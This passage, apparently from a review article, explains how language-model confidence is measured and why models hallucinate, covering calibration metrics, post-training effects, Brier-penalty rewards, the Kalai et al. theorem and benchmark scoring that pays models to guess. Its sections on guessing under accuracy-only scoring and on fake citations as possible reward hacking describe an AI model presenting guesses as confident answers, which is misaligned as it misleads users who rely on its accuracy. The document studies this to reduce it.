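For the model with two levels of confidence, the sum is 0.005 − 0.010 + 0.210. For the model with one level, the first two parts are zero. Uncertainty is by far the largest part in both cases, which makes it hard to compare Brier scores between models that differ in accuracy.

A model can also discriminate well between its right and wrong answers while being badly calibrated. Suppose it gave 99 per cent confidence to each of its 70 right answers and 98 per cent to each of its 30 wrong ones. Its AUROC would be 1, and anyone who noticed the pattern could find every error, but its Brier score would be about 0.29. A developer could fix the calibration by remapping the confidence levels afterwards, but remapping can't separate right answers from wrong ones if the model gave them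 the same confidence.

ECE and AUROC can both miss problems with a model's confidence. With ECE, overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin can cancel out. If a model is 80 per cent confident in its answers about both history and medicine, but gets all of the history questions and 60 per cent of the medical ones right, its calibration error over equal numbers of each is zero, even though it is underconfident about history and overconfident about medicine.

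AUROC depends on the mix of questions, since almost any confidence signal scores well on a test that combines very easy questions with impossible ones. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' self-monitoring, describes an alternative from psychology called the M-ratio. It compares how well a person's or model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with how well it should, given their performance on the task. In one study in the survey, AUROC and the M-ratio ranked the models in exactly opposite orders. But the M-ratio usually requires questions with a fixed set of answers, so it is less useful for open questions.

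### Ways to read a model's confidence

All these measures need a confidence figure for each answer. There are several ways to get one, and they can disagree.

| Method | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Take the probability the model gave to the words of its answer | Doubt about the wording looks like doubt about the fact |
| Agreement across samples | Ask several times and count how often the same answer comes back | A mistake that the model makes every time looks certain |
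| Semantic entropy | Group the sampled answers by meaning and measure how spread out they are | Repeated mistakes again, and errors in the grouping |
| Stated percentage | Ask the model how confident it is | The number may reflect habit more than doubt |
| P(True) | Show the model its own answer and read off the probability it gives to "true" | Models tend to find their own answers plausible |
| P(IK) | Train an extra output to predict, from the question alone, whether the model will be right | It may measure how hard the question is for any model |

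Token probabilities can understate a model's confidence in an answer because the same answer can be worded in many ways. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model asked to name the first US president. It may split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", so that neither scores highly even though the model is certain who it was. Multiple-choice questions avoid this, since the model only has to produce a letter.

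When a model thinks before answering, its thinking has usually settled the answer by the time it writes it, so the words of the final answer have high probability whether or not they are right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports a calibration error of 0.36 when these probabilities were used as the model's confidence on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The probabilities were almost always too high, but they still tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Their AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates the two, was 0.72, the highest of the seven methods compared.

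Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, deals with the problem of wording by treating answers with the same meaning as one. If p_c is the share of sampled answers with meaning c, then:

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

The entropy is 0 when ten replies all name Oasis in different words, and 0.69 (using natural logarithms) when they split evenly between Oasis and another band. It is also 0 when all ten name the same wrong band, because methods based on sampling measure how stable an answer is, not whether it is correct.

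Stated percentages are the only figures on this list that an ordinary user can get by asking once, but they are coarse. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Dai in which more than 75 per cent of the figures that models gave on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on just three values. A scale from 0 to 20 made the figures more informative, although the models' knowledge was the same. Liu and colleagues also report that leading models often fail to express their uncertainty in words. A model may give a different answer each time it is asked the same question and still describe each one as nearly certain.

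### Early results

In an early study, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested T5, BART and GPT-2, all small by later standards, and found that the models' probabilities were not well calibrated on factual questions.

Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found much better calibration in raw models of up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities the models gave closely matched how often each option was right, and calibration improved as the models got larger. But the models only had to weigh the options against one another, not judge whether any of them was right. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which required that judgment, accuracy and calibration both fell sharply. The largest model chose that option too rarely, even when given 20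 worked examples.

P(True), the probability a model gives that its own answer is correct, tests the second ability more directly. Without examples of the task, it was usually close to 50 per cent and poorly calibrated. With examples, it became reasonably well calibrated, and answers that scored above 50 per cent were much more likely to be right than answers in general. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them helped further, mainly on questions with short answers.

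To train P(IK), the researchers sampled 30 answers to each of a large set of trivia questions. They then trained an extra output to predict, from the model's internal activity, the share of answers that were right. Its predictions came to depend on information in the prompt as well as in the weights. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the largest model had a P(IK) of 18 per cent. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised this to 78 per cent.

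P(IK) could produce these results even if it reflected only how hard a question is for models in general, and not what the particular model doesn't know. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size trained on different text, using questions that only one of them got right.

| | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| Average P(IK) of model A | 46.3% | 40.8% |
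| Average P(IK) of model B | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Each model's P(IK) was higher for the questions it could answer itself, but only by about six points. These questions were probably borderline for both models, which would narrow the gap. Even so, P(IK) seems to mostly reflect how hard a question is in general, and only slightly what the particular model knows. Similarly, a teacher who has never met a student could predict their exam answers fairly well from the difficulty of the questions.

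The study also provided early evidence that post-training can harm calibration. A version that Anthropic had trained on human ratings looked badly calibrated, because this kind of training concentrates probability on whatever earns the most reward. Raising the temperature to 2.5, which divides the model's scores by 2.5 before converting them to probabilities, largely fixed the problem on three tests. With two options, this turns 99 per cent into about 86 per cent. It never changes which option ranks first, so the training had mostly distorted the size of the probabilities rather than the ranking of the options. GPT-4, as described in OpenAI's 2023 report, became the best-known example of a model losing calibration in post-training, and Damani and colleagues cite the report as evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning often has this effect.

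### What post-training does to confidence

The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, found that leading models "continue to give confident but incorrect answers at significant rates", according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. This doesn't by itself show poor calibration, because a well-calibrated model is wrong in one of every 20 answers it gives at 95 per cent confidence. There is also a proof that calibrated models must make some errors about rare facts.

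*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed two families of open models, with seven and eight billion parameters, through successive stages of post-training. At each stage, the models concentrated more of their probability on a single first token. The paper concludes that optimising for reward makes models more confident in their errors, whether the reward reflects human preferences or checkable answers. But concentrated probability is a fault only where accuracy does not rise to match it. Anthropic's experience with temperature also suggests that some of the overconfidence is easy to correct.

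In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) compared three training methods by training three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same maths problems. Supervised fine-tuning trained one copy to imitate correct solutions by a larger model. Reinforcement learning rewarded another copy whenever its final answer was right. On-policy distillation had the third copy generate its own solutions and trained it to match the probabilities that a larger model gave to each token.

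The researchers measured each model's confidence by how strongly it concentrated its probability on a few tokens, both before and throughout its thinking. The AUROC figures below show how well confidence before thinking predicted whether the model would solve a problem. The other columns concern confidence after thinking. Each model attempted every problem many times, and the researchers took the most common answer from either all the attempts or the most confident tenth.

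| Training | AUROC before thinking | Accuracy, all attempts | Accuracy, most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before thinking, the reinforcement learning model's confidence predicted its success worse than chance. On all four tests, the model tended to be more confident about the problems it would fail. Reversing the signal would give an AUROC of 0.68, better than any other model in the table, so the signal still contained some information about difficulty. It may have little to do with self-assessment, though, because the figure comes only from the first token the model would write, and maths solutions often begin with a stock phrase.

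The order changed after the models had done their thinking. Keeping only the most confident attempts raised the accuracy of the model trained by reinforcement learning by 5.4 points but lowered the accuracy of the fine-tuned and distilled models. The reinforcement-learning model's confidence began to separate right solutions from wrong ones once the model had committed to an approach. The distilled model gradually became more confident in wrong solutions than in right ones as it kept thinking.

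In these results, whether a training method improves or damages a model's confidence depends on when that confidence is measured. The results measure discrimination, although Li and colleagues call it calibration. They show whether the model is more confident in its correct attempts than in its wrong ones, but not whether it is right 80 per cent of the time when it is 80 per cent confident. The study used one fairly small model and only maths problems, and two of the four tests had only 30 competition questions each.

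### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning usually gives a model 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, however confident it was. Damani and colleagues asked the model to state its confidence q along with its answer, and subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward:

R = a − (q − a)²

As before, a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Answer | Usual reward | With the Brier penalty |
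|---|---|---|
| Right, 100% confident | 1 | 1 |
| Right, 60% confident | 1 | 0.84 |
| Wrong, 60% confident | 0 | −0.36 |
| Wrong, 100% confident | 0 | −1 |

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports confidence q, the expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by reporting the answer's real chance of being right. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

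A model graded only by a Brier penalty could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence. Adding the usual reward for being right fixes this, but not if the Brier penalty is replaced with a logarithmic one, another standard way to grade probabilities. With the logarithmic penalty, an honest guess with a 30 per cent chance of being right has an expected reward of about −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence gets 0. With the Brier penalty, the same guess has an expected reward of 0.09, so guessing honestly is better.

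The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For many of the questions, they removed some of the paragraphs needed to answer them, so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

| Test | Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
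|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other sets | Usual reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other sets | Brier penalty | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

With the usual reward, the calibration error almost exactly equals the share of wrong answers, as it would if the model claimed to be 100 per cent confident every time. The AUROC of 0.50 fits this explanation, and it means the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

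The Brier penalty helped a great deal and barely reduced accuracy. But most of the improvement in the Brier score required no ability to tell one question from another. On HotpotQA, the score fell from 0.37 to 0.21. A model with the same accuracy that gave 62 per cent confidence on every question would have scored about 0.235, achieving more than four-fifths of that improvement. The rise in AUROC to 0.69 is better evidence of boundary awareness, though at that level many wrong answers still receive as much confidence as right ones.

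Asking the model trained with the usual reward to think about its uncertainty achieved much less, reducing its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the penalty still had an error of only 0.09 when the researchers told it not to think about its uncertainty. A separate classifier, a second copy of the raw model trained to judge the first one's answers, was better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones when both were trained and tested on maths (an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67). However, it transferred less well to other subjects, and running two models takes more compute. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same kind of reward and also uses the confidence that a model states during its thinking.

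### When the subject or the wording changes

Calibration is most useful on questions that nobody has graded, which may differ from the ones developers tested. To measure how well P(IK) transferred, Kadavath and colleagues trained it either on trivia alone or on the first four tasks in the table. Neither version was trained on the school maths problems.

| Test | Trivia only: AUROC | Trivia only: Brier score | Four tasks: AUROC | Four tasks: Brier score |
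|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Writing computer code | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| School maths problems | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.12 |

P(IK) failed in different ways on arithmetic and the last-word task. After training on trivia alone, it already ranked arithmetic questions very well, but the scale of its probabilities did not carry over, and its Brier score was more than four times its later value. A developer could correct much of this with a few graded arithmetic questions. On the last-word task, P(IK) was low for almost every question and poorly separated those the model could answer from those it couldn't, so adjusting the scale would have helped little.

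Damani and colleagues' results look more like the arithmetic case. When their model moved from HotpotQA to the other subjects, its AUROC barely changed, but its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21. A likely reason is that the model had partly learned how hard the training questions were. If it gave 62 per cent confidence on a set of questions but got only 20 per cent of them right, its error would be 0.42. On the new subjects, its confidence in contradictory answers to the same question also added up to more than 100 per cent.

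Models can be underconfident as well as overconfident. Liu and colleagues cite research in which models were underconfident on a coaching task, and other work in which models were mostly overconfident and, unlike people, did not lower their confidence after doing badly. A warning that a chatbot tends to be overconfident may therefore be wrong for a particular user's subject.

Changes of wording are harder to interpret, because fragmentation can make a model's accuracy change with the wording too. A model that can answer the question about Oasis but not the reverse one about the Boardwalk should be confident about the first and doubtful about the second. Its confidence should rise and fall with its accuracy. If confidence falls but accuracy doesn't, users will check answers they could have trusted. They will trust answers they should have checked if only accuracy falls, and in that case the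 model's confidence gives no sign that its knowledge works only in one form.

Models can also give different answers to the same question. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and its staff assessed the replies to 22 of the questions. Many answers were accurate and reliable, but chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules that held in one part of the United Kingdom as if they held everywhere. Some answers were also inconsistent. In the report's title, Full Fact calls these failures together a "confidence problem". The sample is too small to estimate a calibration error, and the staff judged whether replies communicated uncertainty but did not collect probabilities.

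A person who asks a chatbot a question only once cannot tell that it would answer differently the next day unless the reply expresses some doubt. Asking several times would expose this inconsistency, but not an outdated benefit rate that the chatbot repeats every day or a rule for England that it always gives to people in Scotland. To find those errors, a developer would have to compare the chatbot's confidence with its accuracy separately for recent changes and for each UK nation.

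## Why models guess when they do not know

Models could avoid many errors by saying that they do not know, but they often give a specific answer instead. In November 2025, researchers asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for, and all three answered incorrectly. ChatGPT replied "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

The example comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They argue that pre-training leads a raw model to state falsehoods about facts it cannot predict, even if its training text contains no errors. Post-training could teach the model to hold back, but most tests count only right answers, so developers who want high scores end up with models that guess. The first part of this argument is a theorem. The second combines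 a simple calculation with a claim about how developers behave. (Three of the four researchers have worked at OpenAI.)

### Turning a language model into a classifier

A language model gives every possible text a probability, so anyone can use it to sort statements into valid and invalid ones. Kalai and colleagues imagine a test of plausible statements, half of them valid and from the same source as the training text, and half of them errors picked at random. The model counts as judging a statement valid if the statement's probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. This is the probability each error would get if the model spread all its probability evenly over the errors.

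The theorem links the model's mistakes on this test to the errors it makes when it writes:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model generates an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the test statements that it misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.
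- δ measures how far the model departs from a weak form of calibration. Take all the statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. δ is the difference between how often the model generates them and how often they occur in real text.

The proof deals separately with the two mistakes a classifier can make. If the model accepts an error as valid, it generates that error with probability above 1/|E|. The same error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

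If the model rejects valid statements, it has given each of them a low probability. A calibrated model generates low-probability statements about as often as they occur in real text. The valid ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of this output, so the rest must be errors. The factor of two appears again because valid statements make up only half of the test.

Suppose a model has never seen a particular person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Because this is just below the threshold of 1/364, the model rejects every date. It therefore misjudges only the true half of the test, which makes err_iiv 0.5. With δ at zero, the theorem implies that the model will state a wrong date at least 99.7 per cent of the time (1 − 1/364). Its actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7 per cent.

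Even a model that has learned nothing and gives every text the same probability satisfies the calibration condition. Pre-training pushes δ towards zero because δ equals the slope of the training loss as all the probabilities above the threshold are scaled up or down together. If δ is not zero, some rescaling would lower the loss, and training will find it if the model is flexible enough.

The bound allows a low error rate only if δ is large. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it generates that reply far more often than it appears in real text. A model that only recites its error-free training text also makes no errors, but it never generates true statements it has not seen. Pre-training penalises both models because they predict real text badly.

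The theorem does not explain why a model misclassifies statements. One possible reason is that the model's design cannot capture the pattern. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint of the article, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the example of trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it. Such a model cannot tell whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind" or "his mind", because it sees only "out of". If half of the sentences begin with "She" and half with "He", it will be wrong at least half the time.

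Modern models have trouble counting letters because they process text as tokens rather than individual letters. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which generates reasoning before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

### Facts that follow no pattern

A model can also misclassify statements because there is no pattern to learn. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* describes a distinction that Kalai and Vempala drew in 2024 between systematic facts, such as sums, which follow from rules, and arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which a model can learn only by seeing them.

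For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove a more specific bound, which extends the 2024 result to cover questions and abstentions. With a probability of at least 99 per cent:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and sr, the singleton rate, is the share of them whose question is answered exactly once in the data. |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, and the bound uses the question with the fewest. The term containing N allows for chance in which facts appear in the training data.

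If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in training, a calibrated raw model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Corrections lower this bound to about 19 per cent with a billion examples and to about 8 per cent with a million.

The bound relies on Alan Turing's method for estimating the missing mass, the chance that the next item drawn from a source has not appeared before. Removing one mention of a person's birthday from the training data would remove that birthday entirely only if it had appeared exactly once. The share of birthday mentions that are the only one for that person therefore estimates how often a new mention would be about someone whose birthday has not appeared before.

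If that share is 20 per cent, about 20 per cent of new mentions will be of people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A calibrated model has to name dates for these people about as often as real text does, and nearly all of its dates will be wrong. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* uses the fact that training cannot depend on answers missing from the data. It can therefore treat the missing birthdays as if they were picked at random after training, so the classifier does no better than a coin toss on them.

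The bound uses the once-mentioned birthdays only to estimate how many birthdays the data leaves out. It does not imply that models get the once-mentioned ones wrong. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm that memorises every fact it sees, even once, and guesses only about facts it has not seen. Its error rate is close to the singleton rate, so the bound could not be much higher.

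The 20 per cent is also a share of mentions rather than people. Suppose the training data mentions 20 people's birthdays once each and 80 people's ten times each. A fifth of the people have their birthdays mentioned only once, but they account for just 20 of the 820 mentions, so the singleton rate is 2.4 per cent. The theorem assumes that users ask about each birthday in proportion to how often the training data mentions it. Users who ask about obscure people more often than that will see more errors.

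Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how a model's errors relate to the share of its training facts that it sees only once. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 facts about films. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of the models' statements that were false rose from about 0 to 50 per cent. The models' calibration also got worse, which would explain why errors rose more slowly than the share of facts seen once.

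Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies, repeating some of the examples to harm the models' calibration. If the theory is right, this could reduce errors, because greater miscalibration (δ) lowers the minimum error rate the theory predicts. In T5-Small, repeating 5 per cent of the examples ten times late in training cut false statements by about 40 per cent. But late repetition made two GPT-2 models produce more false statements, and early repetition reduced them by only 8 to 10 per cent. Most current assistants are closer in design to GPT-2, so the 40 per cent reduction is a poor guide to what developers could achieve. Miao and Kearns also did not strictly check the inequality, so their results support the direction of the relationship more than its exact size.

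### When guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" about birthdays it has never seen, but tests that score only accuracy discourage this. A right answer gets one point, and a wrong answer or an abstention gets none, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, marks replies out of ten. Its suggested scores are 3 or 4 for an unhelpful reply and 5 or 6 for a fair one that contains hallucinations.

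SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, shows how much the choice of score can matter. *Measuring short-form factuality* (2024), which introduced it, grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. It describes an ideal model as one that answers as many questions correctly as possible and does not attempt those it is unsure about. But developers often report only the share of correct answers. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on the questions, first without and then with an instruction to make a best guess.

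| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right when told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 21.8% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.2% |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it also gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two once both models were told that guessing carried no penalty.

GPT-5-mini also seems to have chosen well when to abstain. Of the answers it gave without being told to guess, 43 per cent were right. Telling it to guess made it answer another 62 per cent of the questions but raised the share it got right by only about 6 points, so roughly one in ten of its extra guesses was right. (This assumes that its other answers stayed about the same.)

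These error rates are much higher than users would normally see, because the questions are meant to be hard. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, most of them had to make GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate to be included.

The usual way to discourage guessing is to penalise errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of:

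p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). That value is the threshold t, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds t. Rearranging gives the penalty that produces any chosen threshold:

L = t/(1 − t)

For an answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right, the best choice depends on the penalty.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score at p = 0.6 | Better choice |
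|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | Abstain |

Kalai and colleagues credit this approach to C. K. Chow, who worked out in 1970 when a pattern-recognition system should refuse to classify an input. A tester can get the same effect without a penalty by giving one point for a correct answer, t points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer. If t is 0.75, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 75 per cent. Some school exams have long used penalties for wrong answers, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

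### Stating the penalty in the question

Students usually know how an exam will be marked, but most tests for language models have not stated the penalty for a wrong answer. The instructions therefore don't specify whether a model should answer at 50 per cent confidence or only at 90 per cent. The right threshold rises with the penalty, so a model that is too cautious or too bold for the hidden scoring rule will do badly. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the rule in each question, which they call an open rubric, and adding such rules to the main benchmarks.

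To test the idea, they ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all of SimpleQA and measured whether a simple remedy for hallucination, a consistency check, would raise scores under each scoring method. The model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. Each cell in the table shows the average score without the check, followed by the average score with it.

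| Model | Rule hidden, L = 0 | Rule hidden, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check made the models much more reliable, but it lowered every model's score when the rule was hidden and errors carried no penalty. Readers can work out the gain in reliability from the first two columns, because the score at L = 1 is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. For GPT-5, the check cut wrong answers from about 44 to 14 per cent of questions, but right answers also fell from 49 to 42 per cent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check.

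The check raised scores in every other column, and Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics consistently encourage developers to adopt it, but this overstates the effect of stating the rule. With a penalty of 1, the check helped whether or not the model knew the rule, so the penalty alone was enough. With the rule stated and no penalty, the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers when they disagreed, instead of abstaining. The small gains in that column therefore come from the second attempt and do not show that scoring by accuracy alone can reward abstention.

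At a penalty of 1, stating the rule did raise the scores of all four models, even without the check. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. The models must have been able to identify some of the answers they were likely to get wrong, but they withheld them only when told that errors would be penalized.

The models answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75 per cent of a model's answers were right, although the rule was to answer only when more than 75 per cent sure. The models may have been overconfident, as Kalai and colleagues conclude, or they may not have applied the rule to the confidence they had.

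### Whether the theorem applies to assistants

People mostly use models that have gone through post-training, which can damage calibration, as it did with GPT-4. The theorem therefore does not show that assistants must hallucinate, and Kalai and colleagues say that only base models have to. They note that a program could avoid hallucinating entirely by answering only what its database of questions and answers and its calculator cover, and replying "I don't know" to everything else.

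Kalai and colleagues say that a well-behaved assistant should be poorly calibrated to its training text. An assistant that says "I don't know" far more often than people do in writing is poorly calibrated in this sense (it has a large δ), but its stated confidence can still match how often it is right.

The two senses also differ in the birthday example. A raw model that gives every date a probability of 1/365 represents its ignorance accurately. The falsehood appears when the model has to produce one date, because the sentence "She was born on 3 July" doesn't indicate how unlikely it is to be true.

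Some critics think that hallucination is unavoidable even after post-training. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. An answer of "I don't know" also fails to match the truth, so the proof does not rule out a model that abstains whenever it would otherwise be wrong. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a rebuttal of the preprint, argues that hallucination comes from the structure of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. On this view, better incentives can change only how the problem looks, and fixing it requires adding other components to the system.

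The two sides agree that a raw model will produce falsehoods, but not on whether teaching it to abstain solves the problem or only hides it. For a user, the problem is solved if the model reliably says "I don't know" instead of inventing an answer. But to do that, the model needs some usable sign that it doesn't know, and the theorem does not show that it has one.

The missing-mass argument is also limited to facts that are absent from the training data, while many errors concern facts that a model has stored. Most of GPT-5.2's errors on WikiProfile were failures to recall such facts. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) likewise concludes that larger models can go wrong despite knowing the answer. The general theorem still covers these errors, since a model that gives a stored fact too low a probability misclassifies it, but it does not explain why recall failed. The case for penalising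 guesses still holds, because a model that cannot recall a fact has the same reason to abstain as one that never learned it.

Invented references are also hard to explain by missing mass. Most publications appear many times in the training data because authors publicise their work, yet models are known for making up citations. Kalai and colleagues correctly reply that this does not contradict a lower bound. They suggest that neural networks may be a poor way to store titles. Their explanation for one of the best-known kinds of hallucination therefore relies on the less precise part of their account.

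### Whether scoring causes the guessing

The calculation proves that guessing earns the most points under accuracy scoring, but not that assistants guess for that reason. That explanation also requires developers to choose training methods and models partly by their benchmark scores. This is very plausible, but the article does not measure how much of the guessing results from it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) similarly criticizes Kalai and colleagues for blaming both a model's inability to retrieve a fact and its reward for not abstaining, without separating the two in an experiment.

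Training experiments provide the best evidence that rewards matter. When Damani and colleagues penalised misplaced confidence, for example, their model became much better calibrated. These experiments do not show whether changing public benchmarks would lead developers to change their rewards.

Human ratings could also lead models to guess, even without benchmarks. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so training on their preferences rewards plausible inventions. If this is a large part of the cause, developers will have to change what they ask raters to reward as well as rewrite benchmarks. But the evidence is mixed. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which training on human feedback reduced hallucination, including the repetition of conspiracy theories, and *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*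 (2026) describes the overall effect as still debated.

A raw model also learns any falsehoods in its training data. Kalai and colleagues accept this and list other causes of hallucination, such as questions unlike anything in training and problems that no computer could solve in a reasonable time. They assume error-free data because it makes their result stronger. If a model hallucinates even when trained only on true statements, cleaning up the data cannot fully prevent hallucination.

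OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, also argues that improving accuracy will not eliminate hallucinations, because some questions have no answer that a model could find, however large it is and however well it searches. It adds that small models can avoid hallucinating too. A small model that knows no Māori can easily say so, whereas one that knows a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

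OpenAI argues that even a good test for hallucination has little influence against hundreds of others that reward guessing. This is a reasonable argument for changing the main benchmarks, though a buyer who cared mostly about reliability could still give the hallucination test more weight.

### Penalties outside tests

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests with unstated penalties for errors are more realistic in one respect, because users rarely tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be. They defend stated penalties partly because testers would otherwise have to agree on how bad each error is.

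The academic Wei Xing doubts that users would accept the result. In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, he asks what would happen if ChatGPT said "I don't know" to 30 per cent of queries, which he calls a conservative estimate based on the preprint. However, the preprint's figure of 20 per cent is only an illustration about birthdays and does not measure how often people ask questions that a model cannot answer. Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* quotes Xing as accepting that the approach may suit systems that manage critical business operations or infrastructure, where errors cost more than the extra computing. But he says that consumer products still dominate, and that their users want confident answers to any question.

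If Xing is right about what users want, companies have a commercial reason to build models that guess, and new benchmarks would not remove it. But a model could give its best guess and label it as one, instead of answering confidently or refusing. The scoring rule has categories only for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so it cannot account for that label. Kalai and colleagues describe this scheme as deliberately simple and would like future tests to give credit for hedged answers.

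The right confidence threshold for answering also depends on the question. A made-up expansion of the acronym PGGB might cause some confusion, while a made-up weight limit for a lift could get someone killed. Users are unlikely to state a penalty for wrong answers, so the model has to judge the stakes itself. A test that always states the penalty doesn't measure whether the model can do this.

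## How often models decline to answer, and whether they can be taught to

A penalty for wrong answers means a model can score better by declining some questions, but this helps users only if it declines the right ones. Most of the good reasons to decline have little to do with what a particular model knows.

### Reasons to decline a question

| Reason | Example | Who should decline |
|---|---|---|
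| The answerer lacks the fact | What was the third song at Oasis's first gig? | Anyone who doesn't know |
| Nobody knows | What did Homer look like? | Everyone |
| The premise is false | When did Neil Armstrong set foot on Mars? | Everyone |
| The question leaves something out | Is this dose safe? | Everyone, until the user names the drug and the patient |

Every model should reject the question about Armstrong and ask for more detail about the dose, so a developer can write good replies to questions like these and train any model on them. A model that then handles them well has learned to recognise certain kinds of question. That is useful, though it is little evidence that the model knows its own limits. But whether a model should decline the question about the gig depends on what is stored in its own weights, and the right response may change after more training.

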